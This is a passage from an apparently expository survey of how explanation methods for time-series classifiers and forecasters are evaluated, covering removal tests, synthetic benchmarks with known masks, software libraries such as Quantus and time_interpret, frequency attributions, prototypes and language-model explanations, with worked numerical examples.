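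The larger limitation is that the method only works on a network trained this way from the start, so a hospital can't use it to check a network already in use without replacing that network. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) also reports that the noise lowered the accuracy of classifiers that don't use deep learning. The study therefore dropped the noisy training and ran the test with four different replacements instead.

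### Pooling several replacements and classifiers

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, reasoned that if no single replacement is right, a test should combine several. Their framework, AMEE, uses four:

- the average of all series at the same time step (local mean)
- random values around that average (local Gaussian)
- the average of all series over all time steps (global mean)
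- random values around the overall average (global Gaussian)

AMEE also uses up to five classifiers of different types as referees. For each pairing of a referee and a replacement, it overwrites a growing share of each test series, in the order given by an explainer, and computes the area under the accuracy curve. It rescales these areas from 0 to 1 within each pairing, averages them for each explainer, then rescales the averages and reverses the scale. The resulting score, called explanation power, is 1 for the best explainer and 0 for the worst.

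The researchers tested AMEE on ten synthetic datasets where the correct explanation was known, and included it among the ten explanations to be ranked. On the hardest dataset, the correct explanation ranked only sixth when the test used the local mean or the local Gaussian replacement alone, but first when all four replacement methods were combined. It ranked second with a single referee classifier and first with more. On the easiest datasets, the choice of replacement hardly mattered.

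Explanation power is relative, so the best explainer gets a 1 even if all of them are poor. This makes it important to include a random explanation for comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The local mean assumes that the series line up in time. The average at step 20 is informative if every recording starts with the same movement, but not if each starts at an arbitrary moment.

AMEE also tests whether the highlighted points help classifiers in general to find the right label, whereas Pixel-Flipping tests whether one particular network used them. Suppose a network recognises a heart disease by a faint hum from one hospital's equipment. A correct attribution marks the hum, but it scores badly if the referee classifiers ignore the hum, because they lose no accuracy when it is removed. Jang and colleagues similarly object that every test based on accuracy shifts the focus from the model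 to the data, because it compares predictions with the true labels.

Pooling also can't remove an error that all the replacements share. If none of them makes a flat series look less flat, averaging their scores doesn't help.

These repairs have been slow to reach general software. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, found 52 evaluation metrics in the frameworks they reviewed. Forty-four run on time series, but only two were originally developed for them. Both compare an attribution with a reference mask, so none of the removal tests was designed for this kind of data.

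### What a custom replacement function can fix

Quantus doesn't need a special metric to handle some of these problems, because users can supply their own replacement values. An array with the average of each time step reproduces AMEE's local mean, and a function can draw noise that matches the training data. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023), a benchmark built around Quantus, drew replacements from the same random process that had generated its synthetic series.

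Real recordings don't come with a known generating process, so the user has to choose how to replace the removed values. One option is a function that draws a straight line across each gap. In the smooth bump from the beginning, 1, 2, 2.9, 3, 2.9, 2, 1, if the gap is only the peak, the line fills it with 2.9, which creates no jump but leaves nearly all of the evidence in place. If the gap covers the middle five values, the line fills it with 1s and the bump disappears. How much the function removes therefore depends on the length of the gap. The right length depends on how long the relevant patterns are, which is part of what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

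A replacement function also can't change how a metric orders the points or summarises the outputs. Opposing effects can still cancel, and an average can still hide the fact that one class responds and another doesn't. To address these problems, the user has to change the score or break it down by class.

A random control can expose a bad choice of replacement. If overwriting random points lowers the output as much as overwriting the highest-ranked ones, either the attribution is poor or the replacement does damage wherever it is used. Running the control separately for each class also shows whether any class's outputs stay the same whichever points are overwritten. If they do, the test can't distinguish a good explanation of that class from a bad one, and the user needs a different replacement for it.

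## Known answers and benchmark libraries for time series

Localisation metrics need no replacement value, only a reference mask. The hard part is getting one for a time series.

### Building a series around its mask

Peter and colleagues point out that many raw signals look like noise even to specialists. Few people could mark the part of a sound wave that shows whether a man or a woman is speaking. Electrocardiograms are an exception, because cardiologists know what many heart conditions look like in them. Right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, produces an M-shaped pattern in one of the leads. But a specialist would have to mark every recording, and the network might identify the condition from some other feature.

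Researchers therefore usually choose the mask first and then build the series to match it. Suppose two sensors each record four time steps of random noise, and the mask covers steps 2 and 3 of sensor B. The researcher adds 1 to these two values for a series in the positive class and subtracts 1 for a series in the negative class.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A, either class | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
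| Sensor B, noise only | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sensor B, positive class | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sensor B, negative class | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

Values outside the box follow the same distribution in both classes, so only the box can reveal the label.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used this method to build a benchmark of 70 datasets, combining seven kinds of background, such as Gaussian noise and periodic signals, with ten box layouts. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. The largest boxes cover more than 35% of the values, and the smallest, which imitate anomalies, cover less than 5%. Some boxes stay in one place and others move from series to series. In two layouts, the label depends on the box's position rather than the sign of the constant.

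They tested ten explainers and a random control on two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They also ran a removal test. Because they knew how the background had been generated, they could overwrite values with newly generated background instead of an arbitrary constant.

### The right moment but the wrong channel

Most explainers found the right time steps but did not separate the informative channels from the uninformative ones within them. If one channel had a high attribution at a given step, nearly all the others did too. Recall across channels was therefore high, but precision was low because the explainers also marked uninformative channels. The type of network affected the scores more than the choice of explainer did, and many combinations of network and explainer did about as well as chance.

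The removal test did not reliably identify the better explainers. In most cases, the explainers whose top-ranked values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed had the lowest precision and recall. Baer and colleagues later found a similar conflict between removal tests and masks when they compared classes.

The quality of the attributions depended on how the data was arranged. An ordinary convolutional network received the whole 50 by 50 table as a picture, and its attributions marked the box correctly, while the temporal convolutional network's did not. Ismail and colleagues also converted handwritten digits into time series. The temporal network's attributions were clear when a digit was one channel of 784 steps, but muddled when it was 28 channels of 28 steps. The researchers concluded that explainers fail to distinguish the time and channel axes, but left the mathematical reason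 open. They do not recommend treating time series as pictures, since this often makes the network less accurate.

Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), scores the two axes separately and works with any explainer:

- Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attributions and add up how much they changed. This sum is the step's score.
- For each step whose score exceeds a threshold, mask the channels one at a time and score each of them in the same way.
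- Multiply the step's score by the channel's score to get the new attribution.

The table shows the effect on plain gradients for the temporal convolutional network. Each number is an area under a curve, and higher is better.

| | Plain gradients | Gradients with TSR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box, precision | 0.328 | 0.381 |
| Fixed box, recall | 0.457 | 0.471 |
| Moving box, precision | 0.229 | 0.326 |
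| Moving box, recall | 0.394 | 0.456 |

TSR improved every score, but precision remained low. A large box covers more than 35% of the values, so even random attributions would have over a third of their total inside it. TSR also did not help SmoothGrad, which already adds noise to the gradients.

The method also requires a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 50 channels, a threshold that keeps a tenth of the steps requires about 300 attributions per series instead of one. A faster variant scores each step and each channel only once, which takes 100 attributions, but it can mark values that don't matter. Suppose the evidence lies in channel A at step 1 and in channel B at step 2. Both steps and both channels get high scores, so multiplying the step and channel scores marks all four combinations, including two that are wrong. *WinTSR* (2024) presents a later version that uses time windows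 and covers regression as well as classification.

### Whether the network uses the box

A reference mask marks where the classes differ in the data, while an attribution should mark what the network used. Quantus' *User guidelines* likewise distinguish results that are true to the data from results that are true to the model, and warn that a network that is accurate for the wrong reasons can affect localisation scores unexpectedly.

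The usual reply is to test only accurate networks. Baer (2026) explains in *xaitimesynth* that if the classes differ only inside the box, a network that classifies well has probably relied on that difference. Ismail and colleagues reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, and Höllig and colleagues set the minimum at 90% for XTSC-Bench.

An accurate network may use only a small part of the box. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a fixed box and a constant of 1, a single value from the box predicts the label with 84% accuracy. The average of three values reaches 96%, so a network could pass the 95% filter by using only three. A large box contains at least 875 values, so a correct attribution for that network would leave more than 99% of the box unmarked and have very low recall. Precision and Relevance Mass Accuracy are safer, because all three values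 lie inside the box. Trained networks probably use more values than this, but the filter doesn't guarantee it. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network might not need all the informative values.

The reply also fails if the data contain clues to the class outside the mask. Baer warns that a network may exploit differences in overall signal statistics that the researcher didn't intend. Rescaling can create such a difference. Suppose each series is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a pattern covering 40% of it raises the values by 1 in class 0 and by 2 in class 1. If the researcher then rescales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the values outside the pattern average about −0.36 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. A network can learn this difference, and a correct attribution would then mark values that the mask excludes.

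Baer and colleagues used these lengths and heights for one of their raised-level datasets and standardised all their series. If they rescaled each series separately, this clue might partly explain why attributions for raised levels agreed so poorly with the masks. The masks and the removal tests disagreed even though nearly all the networks were more than 90% accurate.

For one experiment in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) wrote the model by hand. It adds up the squares of the values in five chosen channels over 26 chosen time steps and ignores everything else. The correct mask is therefore known by definition, but the result applies to a formula and not to a trained network.

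### Running Quantus on synthetic series

XTSC-Bench packages the synthetic approach so that researchers don't have to rebuild it. It takes its explainers from TSInterpret (Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma, 2022), a library for explaining time-series classifiers, and runs Quantus metrics through a wrapper. It provides 60 univariate datasets and 60 multivariate ones with 50 channels each. All series have 50 time steps and follow Ismail and colleagues' method, with six backgrounds and ten layouts. It also includes a trained convolutional network and a trained recurrent network for the datasets.

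The published comparison uses six metrics: Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity, Faithfulness Correlation, Complexity, Relevance Rank Accuracy and Relevance Mass Accuracy. For Faithfulness Correlation, XTSC-Bench draws replacement values from the process that generated the data. This isn't possible with real data, so Höllig and colleagues also tried uniform random values. They found similar scores on average and recommend uniform values for real recordings. However, similar averages could still hide differences between classes or reversed rankings, both of which other researchers have found with real data.

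The comparison covers nine attribution methods. Eight come from using four explainers (plain gradients, Gradient SHAP, SmoothGrad and feature occlusion) with and without TSR. The ninth, LEFTIST, divides a series into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of changing them.

Two further methods, TSEvo and Native Guide, are example-based. They return a copy of the series, altered so that the network would assign it to another class. Höllig and colleagues converted these copies into attributions by dividing the change at each point by the original value. This conversion is rough, because it gives a change from 0.01 to 0.02 twice the weight of a change from 1 to 1.5.

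No explainer was best overall, and none consistently beat plain gradients or occlusion. The example-based methods gave the most complex explanations, and LEFTIST was the least faithful. TSR made explanations slightly simpler, but methods scored slightly better on Relevance Rank Accuracy without it. On univariate data, TSR raised the Relevance Mass Accuracy of plain gradients and lowered that of Gradient SHAP. These results are less favourable to TSR than those of Ismail and colleagues, who introduced it.

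Attributions matched the masks better in univariate series than in multivariate ones, and better for large boxes than for small ones. Chance may account for part of both differences, because Relevance Mass Accuracy tends to be higher when the mask covers more of the input. A box of 30 steps by 30 channels covers 36% of a multivariate series, but the same 30 steps would cover 60% of a series with one channel. The chance correction that Baer and colleagues applied to their precision-recall scores would make these comparisons fairer.

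### Mask information and mask entropy

Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, presents time_interpret, a library that extends Captum with explainers, datasets and metrics for time series. Three of its five datasets have known answers:

- Arma uses a hand-written model that reads only part of the input, like the one in Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiment.
- The hidden Markov dataset has three channels. A hidden state determines whether the second or third channel sets the label at each step, and the first channel never matters.
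- Hawkes consists of events that make later events more likely for a while. An event can be important for a prediction made soon afterwards and irrelevant for a later one, so the correct attribution depends on which moment the user wants to explain.

The other two datasets contain real medical records and have no reference masks. For such data, the library offers removal tests with custom replacement values. Users can also give less weight to altered series that look like outliers, which partly addresses the off-distribution problem.

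The library also contains the two time-series-specific metrics that Peter and colleagues found, mask information and mask entropy. Both come from Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper. They first rescale the attributions so that each value m lies between 0 and 1, then add up a quantity over the values inside the reference mask:

information = −Σ ln(1 − m)

entropy = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

Higher information and lower entropy are better. In the table below, the mask covers two of four values.

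| Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Information | Entropy | Share of information inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 4.61 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 4.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

The third attribution marks everything, but both metrics score it the same as the first, correct one. The fourth marks the wrong half of the series and still gets the same entropy, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5. Entropy measures how sharp an explanation is inside the mask, whether or not it is right. Information measures how strongly the explanation marks the mask, not what it marks elsewhere.

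Crabbé and van der Schaar use entropy as a measure of sharpness and legibility. Peter and colleagues overstate both metrics by describing them as measures of how well an attribution fits a reference mask. The normalised information in the last column of the table, taken from the appendix of the Crabbé and van der Schaar paper, is closer to a measure of fit. It divides the information inside the mask by the total for the whole series. It penalises the third and fourth attributions but doesn't distinguish the first from the second.

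An experiment with hidden Markov data shows how much sharpness can affect the scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared Integrated Gradients with their own explainer, Dynamask. Dynamask learns which values it can blur without changing the prediction, and its training objective pushes each attribution towards 0 or 1. The first two rows of the table show how well each explainer ranks the values inside the mask above those outside it.

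| | Dynamask | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mask information (higher is better) | 224,000 | 5,000 |
| Mask entropy (lower is better) | 400 | 13,900 |

Dynamask ranks the values slightly better, but its mask information is about 45 times as high. Much of that gap arises because Dynamask is designed to produce near-binary attributions.

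The recall score in the same paper has a similar problem. It is the area under the curve of recall against the threshold for counting a value as marked, which equals the average rescaled attribution inside the mask. In the experiment with squared values, Dynamask scored 0.58, while Integrated Gradients, feature occlusion and Shapley value sampling each scored 0.14. But in that model, a value x contributes x² to the output compared with a value of zero, so the true contributions are very uneven. For 130 normally distributed values, dividing each square by the largest square gives an average of about 0.13. The three explainers, whose precision was 0.99 or 1.00, may therefore have scored poorly because they returned the correct contributions.

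Scores from the library also differ from those in the paper. The code of time_interpret, whose Python name is tint, uses logarithms to base 2, so two attributions of 0.9 give an information of 6.64 instead of 4.61 and an entropy of 0.94 instead of 0.65. The information formula is infinite for an attribution of exactly 1, so the code adds a small constant, which makes a single value of 1 count as much as five values of 0.9. By default, the library normalises the attributions before applying these formulas, but this isn't the normalised information from the paper's appendix.

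### What the available libraries contain

Peter and colleagues' survey, from August 2026, shows how little of the available software was made for time series. They ran five searches on GitHub in December 2025 and narrowed the results in stages:

- The searches returned 750 entries.
- Removing duplicates left 589 repositories.
- Dropping those with fewer than four stars and fewer than four forks left 115.
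- A manual check left six. It excluded repositories that didn't claim to support time series, offered too few explainers and metrics, couldn't be installed as a Python package, or lacked adequate documentation.

They also checked the software that these six depend on, but found no further candidates.

| Library | Explainers | Evaluation metrics | Metrics specific to time series | Data with known answers |
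|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 26 | 36 | 0 | No |
| time_interpret | 18 | 17 | 2 | Yes |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 11 | 0 | Yes |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 0 | 0 | No |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | No |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

Quantus and time_interpret share one metric, the area under the ROC curve, and XTSC-Bench takes all its metrics from Quantus. Counting each shared metric once gives 52 metrics. Of these, 27 alter the input, 15 compare the attribution with a reference mask, and 10 do neither.

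Six of the 52 metrics (Continuity, Infidelity, IROF, ROAD, Selectivity and Focus) work only on images. The 44 that Peter and colleagues count as compatible with time series include Region Perturbation, which the Quantus documentation restricts to images, so 43 may be more accurate. They also caution that a compatible metric is not necessarily suitable, because some of these metrics assume each value matters independently of the others. Neighbouring time steps and linked channels break that assumption.

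Only XTSC-Bench and time_interpret include data with known answers, and all of it is synthetic. The survey's text assigns Ismail and colleagues' datasets to XTSC-Bench, but its table lists them under time_interpret. The text is almost certainly right, since Höllig and colleagues describe these datasets as part of XTSC-Bench and Enguehard doesn't mention them. TSInterpret and XTSC-Bench also give access to two large archives of mostly real series, which have class labels but no masks.

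XTSC-Bench is the closest of the six to a ready-made test bench for Quantus metrics on time series, but few people seem to use it. When surveyed, it had four stars, no forks and no updates since October 2023, while Quantus had 631 stars and time_interpret had 71.

The survey covers only classification, and its search of GitHub misses software published elsewhere. It also counts only metrics in libraries, which leaves out those that appear only in the research literature. Schlegel and colleagues' tests, which reverse or average short windows, were designed for time series, but none of the six libraries includes them.

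The search also predates the release of xaitimesynth in March 2026. This package generates univariate and multivariate series from a choice of backgrounds and patterns, and automatically records a mask for each series. It offers eight metrics for comparing attributions with the masks, two of which can correct for the share of the series that the mask covers. It has no explainers or removal tests, so Baer presents it as a complement to libraries such as Quantus. The example in Baer's paper enables z-score normalisation, so anyone who copies it should first check whether a classifier can predict the label from the values outside the mask.

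## Frequencies, linked channels, forecasts and written explanations

Nearly all the metrics so far evaluate attributions for classifiers. Some time-series patterns are hard to express with one number per input value. Other models produce forecasts, and some explanations consist of examples or sentences.

### Patterns in frequency

Vocal cords vibrate at a rate called the fundamental frequency, usually about 90 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. Peter and colleagues trained a network to distinguish male from female speakers in AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken-digit recordings, and explained its predictions for one man and one woman saying "nine". The attributions were scattered across the peaks of the sound wave when plotted over time, but when they were plotted over frequency, the highest ones fell within the usual range for the speaker's sex.

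In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) built the explainer DFT-LRP from two parts. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output back through its layers, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. DFT-LRP adds a step in front of the trained network that converts frequencies back into the original series. The network still receives the same input, so it needs no retraining, and LRP can go one step further back, to the frequencies.

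Let c_k(n) be the part of the value xₙ that comes from frequency k, so that these parts add up to xₙ. If Rₙ is the attribution of time step n, the attribution of frequency k is

R_k = Σₙ Rₙ · c_k(n) / xₙ

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. For the series 3, 1, 3, 1, the output is 4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Constant part | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
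| Alternating part | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Attribution by time step | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The time attribution involves all four steps. The formula assigns 0 to the constant part and 4 to the alternating part, which shows that the model responds only to the alternation. Each attribution adds up to 4.

A localisation metric for such explanations needs a reference mask over frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues made one by generating series from waves and training a network to detect which of four frequencies were present. They measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right frequencies. LRP and Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, and plain gradients scored 0.51. When the series contained strong noise, these scores fell to 0.80 and 0.46. The metric is similar to Relevance Mass Accuracy, but applied to frequencies instead of pixels.

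Real voices are harder to mask because they also contain harmonics, which are multiples of the fundamental frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues' network for recognising male and female voices relied partly on harmonics. For male speakers, its highest average attributions lay at 99–156 Hz, 276–307 Hz and 425–438 Hz. A mask that covered only the fundamental band would penalise correct attributions to the other two ranges.

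This makes disagreements between explainers hard to settle. *FreqRISE* (2024) presents an explainer that masks frequencies and measures the effect on the output. For one AudioMNIST recording, this explainer put most of the attribution on the fundamental frequency, while LRP put most on the second harmonic. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) uses a simpler test with a better-defined answer. It feeds pure waves into a small model and compares the frequency attributions with each filter's known response.

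### Removing a frequency

A removal test must remove the units that the attribution ranks. In the example above, removing the alternating part changes the series to 2, 2, 2, 2, which alters every time step and lowers the output to 0. Overwriting only the first step with 0 gives 0, 1, 3, 1, which reduces the height of the alternating part from 1 to 0.25 and adds a slower wave that the original series didn't contain. Overwriting time steps, in any order, therefore cannot test a ranking of frequencies.

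Vielhaben and colleagues instead set the amplitude of one frequency after another to zero, converted the result back into a sound wave and ran the network on it. They also did the reverse, adding the most relevant frequencies to an empty signal. On digit recognition, LRP gave the best results in both tests. The area under its removal curve, where lower is better, was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for plain gradients.

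Zeroing a frequency can also produce inputs unlike the training data. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that the artifacts may differ between time and frequency, so removal scores can't reliably show which of the two the network depends on more. They also found that LRP's entropy was 6.00 for frequencies and 6.69 for time steps. But a recording of 8,000 values has only about 4,000 distinct frequencies, and halving the number of features lowers the maximum entropy by ln 2, or 0.69. If the calculation counted each frequency once, the smaller number of features could explain the whole difference.

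Peter and colleagues found no metric designed for frequencies in the libraries they surveyed. Quantus users could try to build a test by passing the frequencies as input and adding a first step to the model that converts them back to a series. They would need to specify zero as the replacement value, because the lowest frequency coefficient can be a large negative number, which represents a strong wave.

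Such tests would be useful because frequency attributions can expose faults that don't show up in time attributions. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every training recording of "zero", and the network then labeled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker said. Its time attributions looked much like those of a normal network, except in the silence before and after the digit. Its frequency attributions were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. A heartbeat classifier had a similar fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. For 44.3% of the recordings, the signal's average level received the highest attribution, which is not what a cardiologist would look at.

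### Channels that matter together

Peter and colleagues use right bundle branch block, a heart condition that changes the electrocardiogram in leads V1 and V6, to show why some diagnoses require several channels. Suppose v₁ and v₆ are each 1 when the typical pattern is present in that lead and 0 otherwise. One model requires both patterns, and another adds half a point for each.

| Patterns removed | Both needed: v₁ × v₆ | Half a point each: ½v₁ + ½v₆ |
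|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| V1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| V6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

SHAP assigns 0.5 to each lead in both models, so its attributions can't distinguish the models. For the first model, no pair of numbers predicts every removal correctly. Attributions of 1 and 1 match the single removals but predict a drop of 2, instead of the actual 1, when both patterns are removed. A metric such as Infidelity would penalize the explainer for this error, although the format of the explanation causes it.

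A suitable explanation would include a number for the pair, and a metric could compare it with the interaction

f(both) − f(V1 only) − f(V6 only) + f(neither)

which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Twelve leads have 66 pairs, which is manageable. But 12 leads with 1,000 time steps each have about 72 million pairs of values, and linked events may occur at different times in different leads. The test would need to group values into segments first. It would also need realistic replacements, because all the leads record the same heart, and a blank V6 beside 11 normal leads looks like a loose electrode.

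DFT-LRP doesn't solve this problem. Vielhaben and colleagues note that it can process each channel separately but can't reveal interactions between them.

### Forecasts and anomalies

A classifier's output drops when its probability for a class falls, but a forecast is a sequence of numbers, and a lower forecast isn't necessarily worse. For example, if altering one input changes a model's forecast for the next three days from 10, 12, 11 to 10, 9, 11, the second day's value is lower but not necessarily less accurate.

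| Property of the forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Value on day 2 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Last day minus first day | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The altered input matters for day 2 but not for the overall trend, so an attribution is only meaningful for a stated property. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, built an explainer on this idea. It makes a small, smooth change around one point of the input and calculates

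r = (π(ŷ′) − π(ŷ)) / Δ

where π is the chosen property, ŷ and ŷ′ are the forecasts before and after the change, and Δ is the distance between the two inputs. It averages the result over several changes, in their experiments of 1%, 5% and 10% in each direction.

They tested seven forecasting methods on ten datasets, with 20 time steps as input and 20 as output. Models whose forecasts depended almost entirely on the last input step had an average error of 0.96, where 1 is the error of a naive forecast. Models with a clear seasonal pattern averaged 0.42. On monthly rainfall, for example, the best model linked each forecast month to the same month a year earlier.

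These patterns are plausible, but they don't test whether the attributions are faithful, because an explanation can describe a poor model correctly. The comparison with two other explainers, ShapTime and TS-MULE, covers a single series and features such as level of detail and computation, but includes no faithfulness score. ShapTime does need much more computation at the finest level of detail, where it evaluates every subset of the input steps (about a million for 20 steps), while PAX-TS needs about 120 altered inputs with these settings.

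A removal test for forecasts could measure how far the chosen property of the forecast, rather than the class probability, moves in either direction. Measuring the increase in forecast error instead would mix the model's behaviour with the quality of its predictions, as accuracy-based tests of classifiers do. A naive forecast that repeats the last value would be a useful check, because a correct attribution must assign all the importance to the last time step.

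PAX-TS also measures how strongly each input channel affects each output channel. On ETTh1, a seven-channel electricity dataset, one model's forecasts for channels 0 and 2 depended more on channel 5 than on those channels' own past values. The method changes one channel at a time, so it can't detect when two input channels matter only in combination.

An anomaly detector may return only a score for how unusual a series is, not a class label. An explanation can then be tested by replacing the values it highlights with normal ones and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose a detector's score is the largest deviation from 20 °C, and the readings are 20, 20, 35, 20. Replacing 35 with 20 lowers the score from 15 to 0, but replacing it with 0 raises the score to 20. The test therefore needs replacement values that count as normal. It should also check whether the score falls below the alarm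 threshold.

### Later data, padding and uneven gaps

If a hospital system raises an alarm at noon, an explanation of that alarm should not use a reading from 3 p.m. Peter and colleagues describe Time Forward Tunnel, an add-on for explainers in time_interpret that enforces this rule by calculating the attribution of each time point only from earlier points. A metric could test the rule by changing all the data after noon and checking that the explanation stays the same. An explainer can break the rule even if the network doesn't, for example by using the whole day's average as a replacement value.

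Series of different lengths cause another problem, because many networks require inputs of a fixed length. Vielhaben and colleagues padded shorter AudioMNIST recordings with zeros to 8,000 values. If half of a recording is padding, removing 800 random values removes only about 400 real ones. If an attribution merely ranks the padding last, removing its top 800 values removes 800 real ones, so it can beat the random control without identifying anything important. A fair test would draw its random control from the real values only and check separately whether the network uses the recording's length.

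Medical measurements often come at irregular times. If a patient has blood tests at 8:00 and 14:00 and the software fills an hourly table with the latest result, the first result appears six times. Overwriting one copy leaves five, so the removal test has to overwrite all six. Irregular timing is also a problem for DFT-LRP, because its Fourier transform assumes evenly spaced values.

### Counterfactuals and prototypes

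A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The changed input should alter the prediction, stay close to the original and look realistic, but these aims can conflict. Suppose a model reports a spike whenever a value exceeds 3, and the series is 1, 1, 5, 1. Changing it to 1, 1, 2.9, 1 alters the answer with a smaller edit than changing it to 1, 1, 1, 1, so a metric that measures only distance would rank the first change higher, even though the result still looks like a spike.

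Attribution metrics don't measure any of this. XTSC-Bench can score counterfactuals only after converting them into attributions, and the conversion discards the information about whether the prediction changed. Only four of the 51 explainers in Peter and colleagues' survey are counterfactual methods.

Prototype explanations compare an input with typical examples that the network has learned, such as a normal and an abnormal heartbeat. The comparison takes place in the network's latent space, an internal representation with fewer dimensions than the input. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, write that Quantus has only three metrics for prototypes, with a focus on images. They developed ProtoScore, which averages nine scores, each meant to run from 0 to 1. These are four of them:

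- Correctness is the share of inputs that get the same prediction as their prototype.
- Continuity measures whether an input keeps the same or a similar prototype after slight noise.
- Compactness is exp(−0.08(M − 1)) for M prototypes, which gives 0.79 for four and 0.49 for ten.
- Input Completeness is the share of data clusters that have a prototype near their centre.

They compared two methods, MAP and MSP, on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, with five models each. MAP's total scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.68, and MSP's from 0.56 to 0.64. Nearly all of this gap comes from Input Completeness, on which four of the five MSP models scored 0. Without it, both methods average 0.66, so MAP's lead depends on the choice of criteria and on weighting them equally.

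Several scores also depend on the scale of the latent space. Consistency, for example, compares prototypes from repeated training runs and is calculated as exp(−distance). An average distance of 1 gives a score of 0.37. Halving all the latent coordinates raises it to 0.61, even if the next layer compensates so that every prediction stays the same.

### Explanations in words

A language model can explain a series in a sentence, such as "The value jumps at step 35." The sentence may be true of the data without describing what led the model to its answer, so these two properties need separate tests.

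Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested whether written explanations of time series are true. They generated 500 series with ten types of question, such as those about spikes, trends or changes in variability. Each series came with a correct explanation, one with slightly wrong numbers and one that was plainly wrong. In one series, the value rises from 16.17 to 89.20, an increase of about 452%, but the explanation with slightly wrong numbers gives 470%.

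| Task for the six language models | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Write a correct explanation | 0.13–0.38 | – |
| Pick the best of three explanations | 0.41–0.84 | 0.33 |
| Grade one explanation as correct, partly correct or wrong | 0.29–0.72 | 0.33 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations more reliably than they write them. This holds for the best judges, but the comparison overstates how well the weaker ones judge. The wrong explanations were deliberately wordy and hedged, so a model could reach an accuracy of 0.50 by rejecting them on style and guessing between the other two. Two of the six models did no better than that. Most of the six were small or old by 2026 standards, so current models may do better.

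*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Its benchmark has 4,856 records from finance and traffic. A language model receives a series and a description of an event, predicts what happens next and explains its prediction. Some pairs of records differ only in the series or only in the event, and the difference should change the answer.

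In one such pair, a share price had fallen from 100 to 89.8, and the news was either an analyst's downgrade or an upgrade. The model MiniMax-M3 correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but predicted a strong fall both times.

When the series changed in traffic records, eight of ten models cited the changed factor in more than 90% of pairs. When a model cited it, both predictions were correct in less than 22% of cases. In a sample of traffic pairs with a changed series, people got both answers right in 46.7% of pairs, compared with 30.0% for the best model. In finance, the figures were 53.3% for people and 20.0% for the best model.

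The other 78% of explanations were not necessarily unfaithful. Gong and colleagues count a claim as supported only if both predictions match the expected answers, which mostly come from rules they set. A model that reacted to the changed traffic but predicted too large an effect would therefore fail, as would one that ignored the change. A separate score for whether the prediction moved at all would distinguish these cases.

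Quantus can't score free-written explanations like these, and its support for attributions over words is partial. The Quantus code lists text as a data type, and a tutorial from the INVICTA Spring School (2024) mentions language data as a possible use of the library. A reply in the discussion Quantus' *NLP data and model support* recommends metrics that don't alter the input, such as those for complexity and randomisation. Version 0.6.0 added initial support for text classifiers from the Hugging Face Transformers library, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. An older tutorial by Sereda measures how much word attributions change when words are misspelled, but it relies on an unreleased version of Quantus and is labelled "not a working example yet". For Integrated Gradients, it reports an average change of 0.24 and a maximum of 0.19. A maximum can't be lower than the average of the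 same values, so either the two metrics used different random misspellings or the code had a fault.

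## Tabular data: mixed columns, dependent columns and tree models

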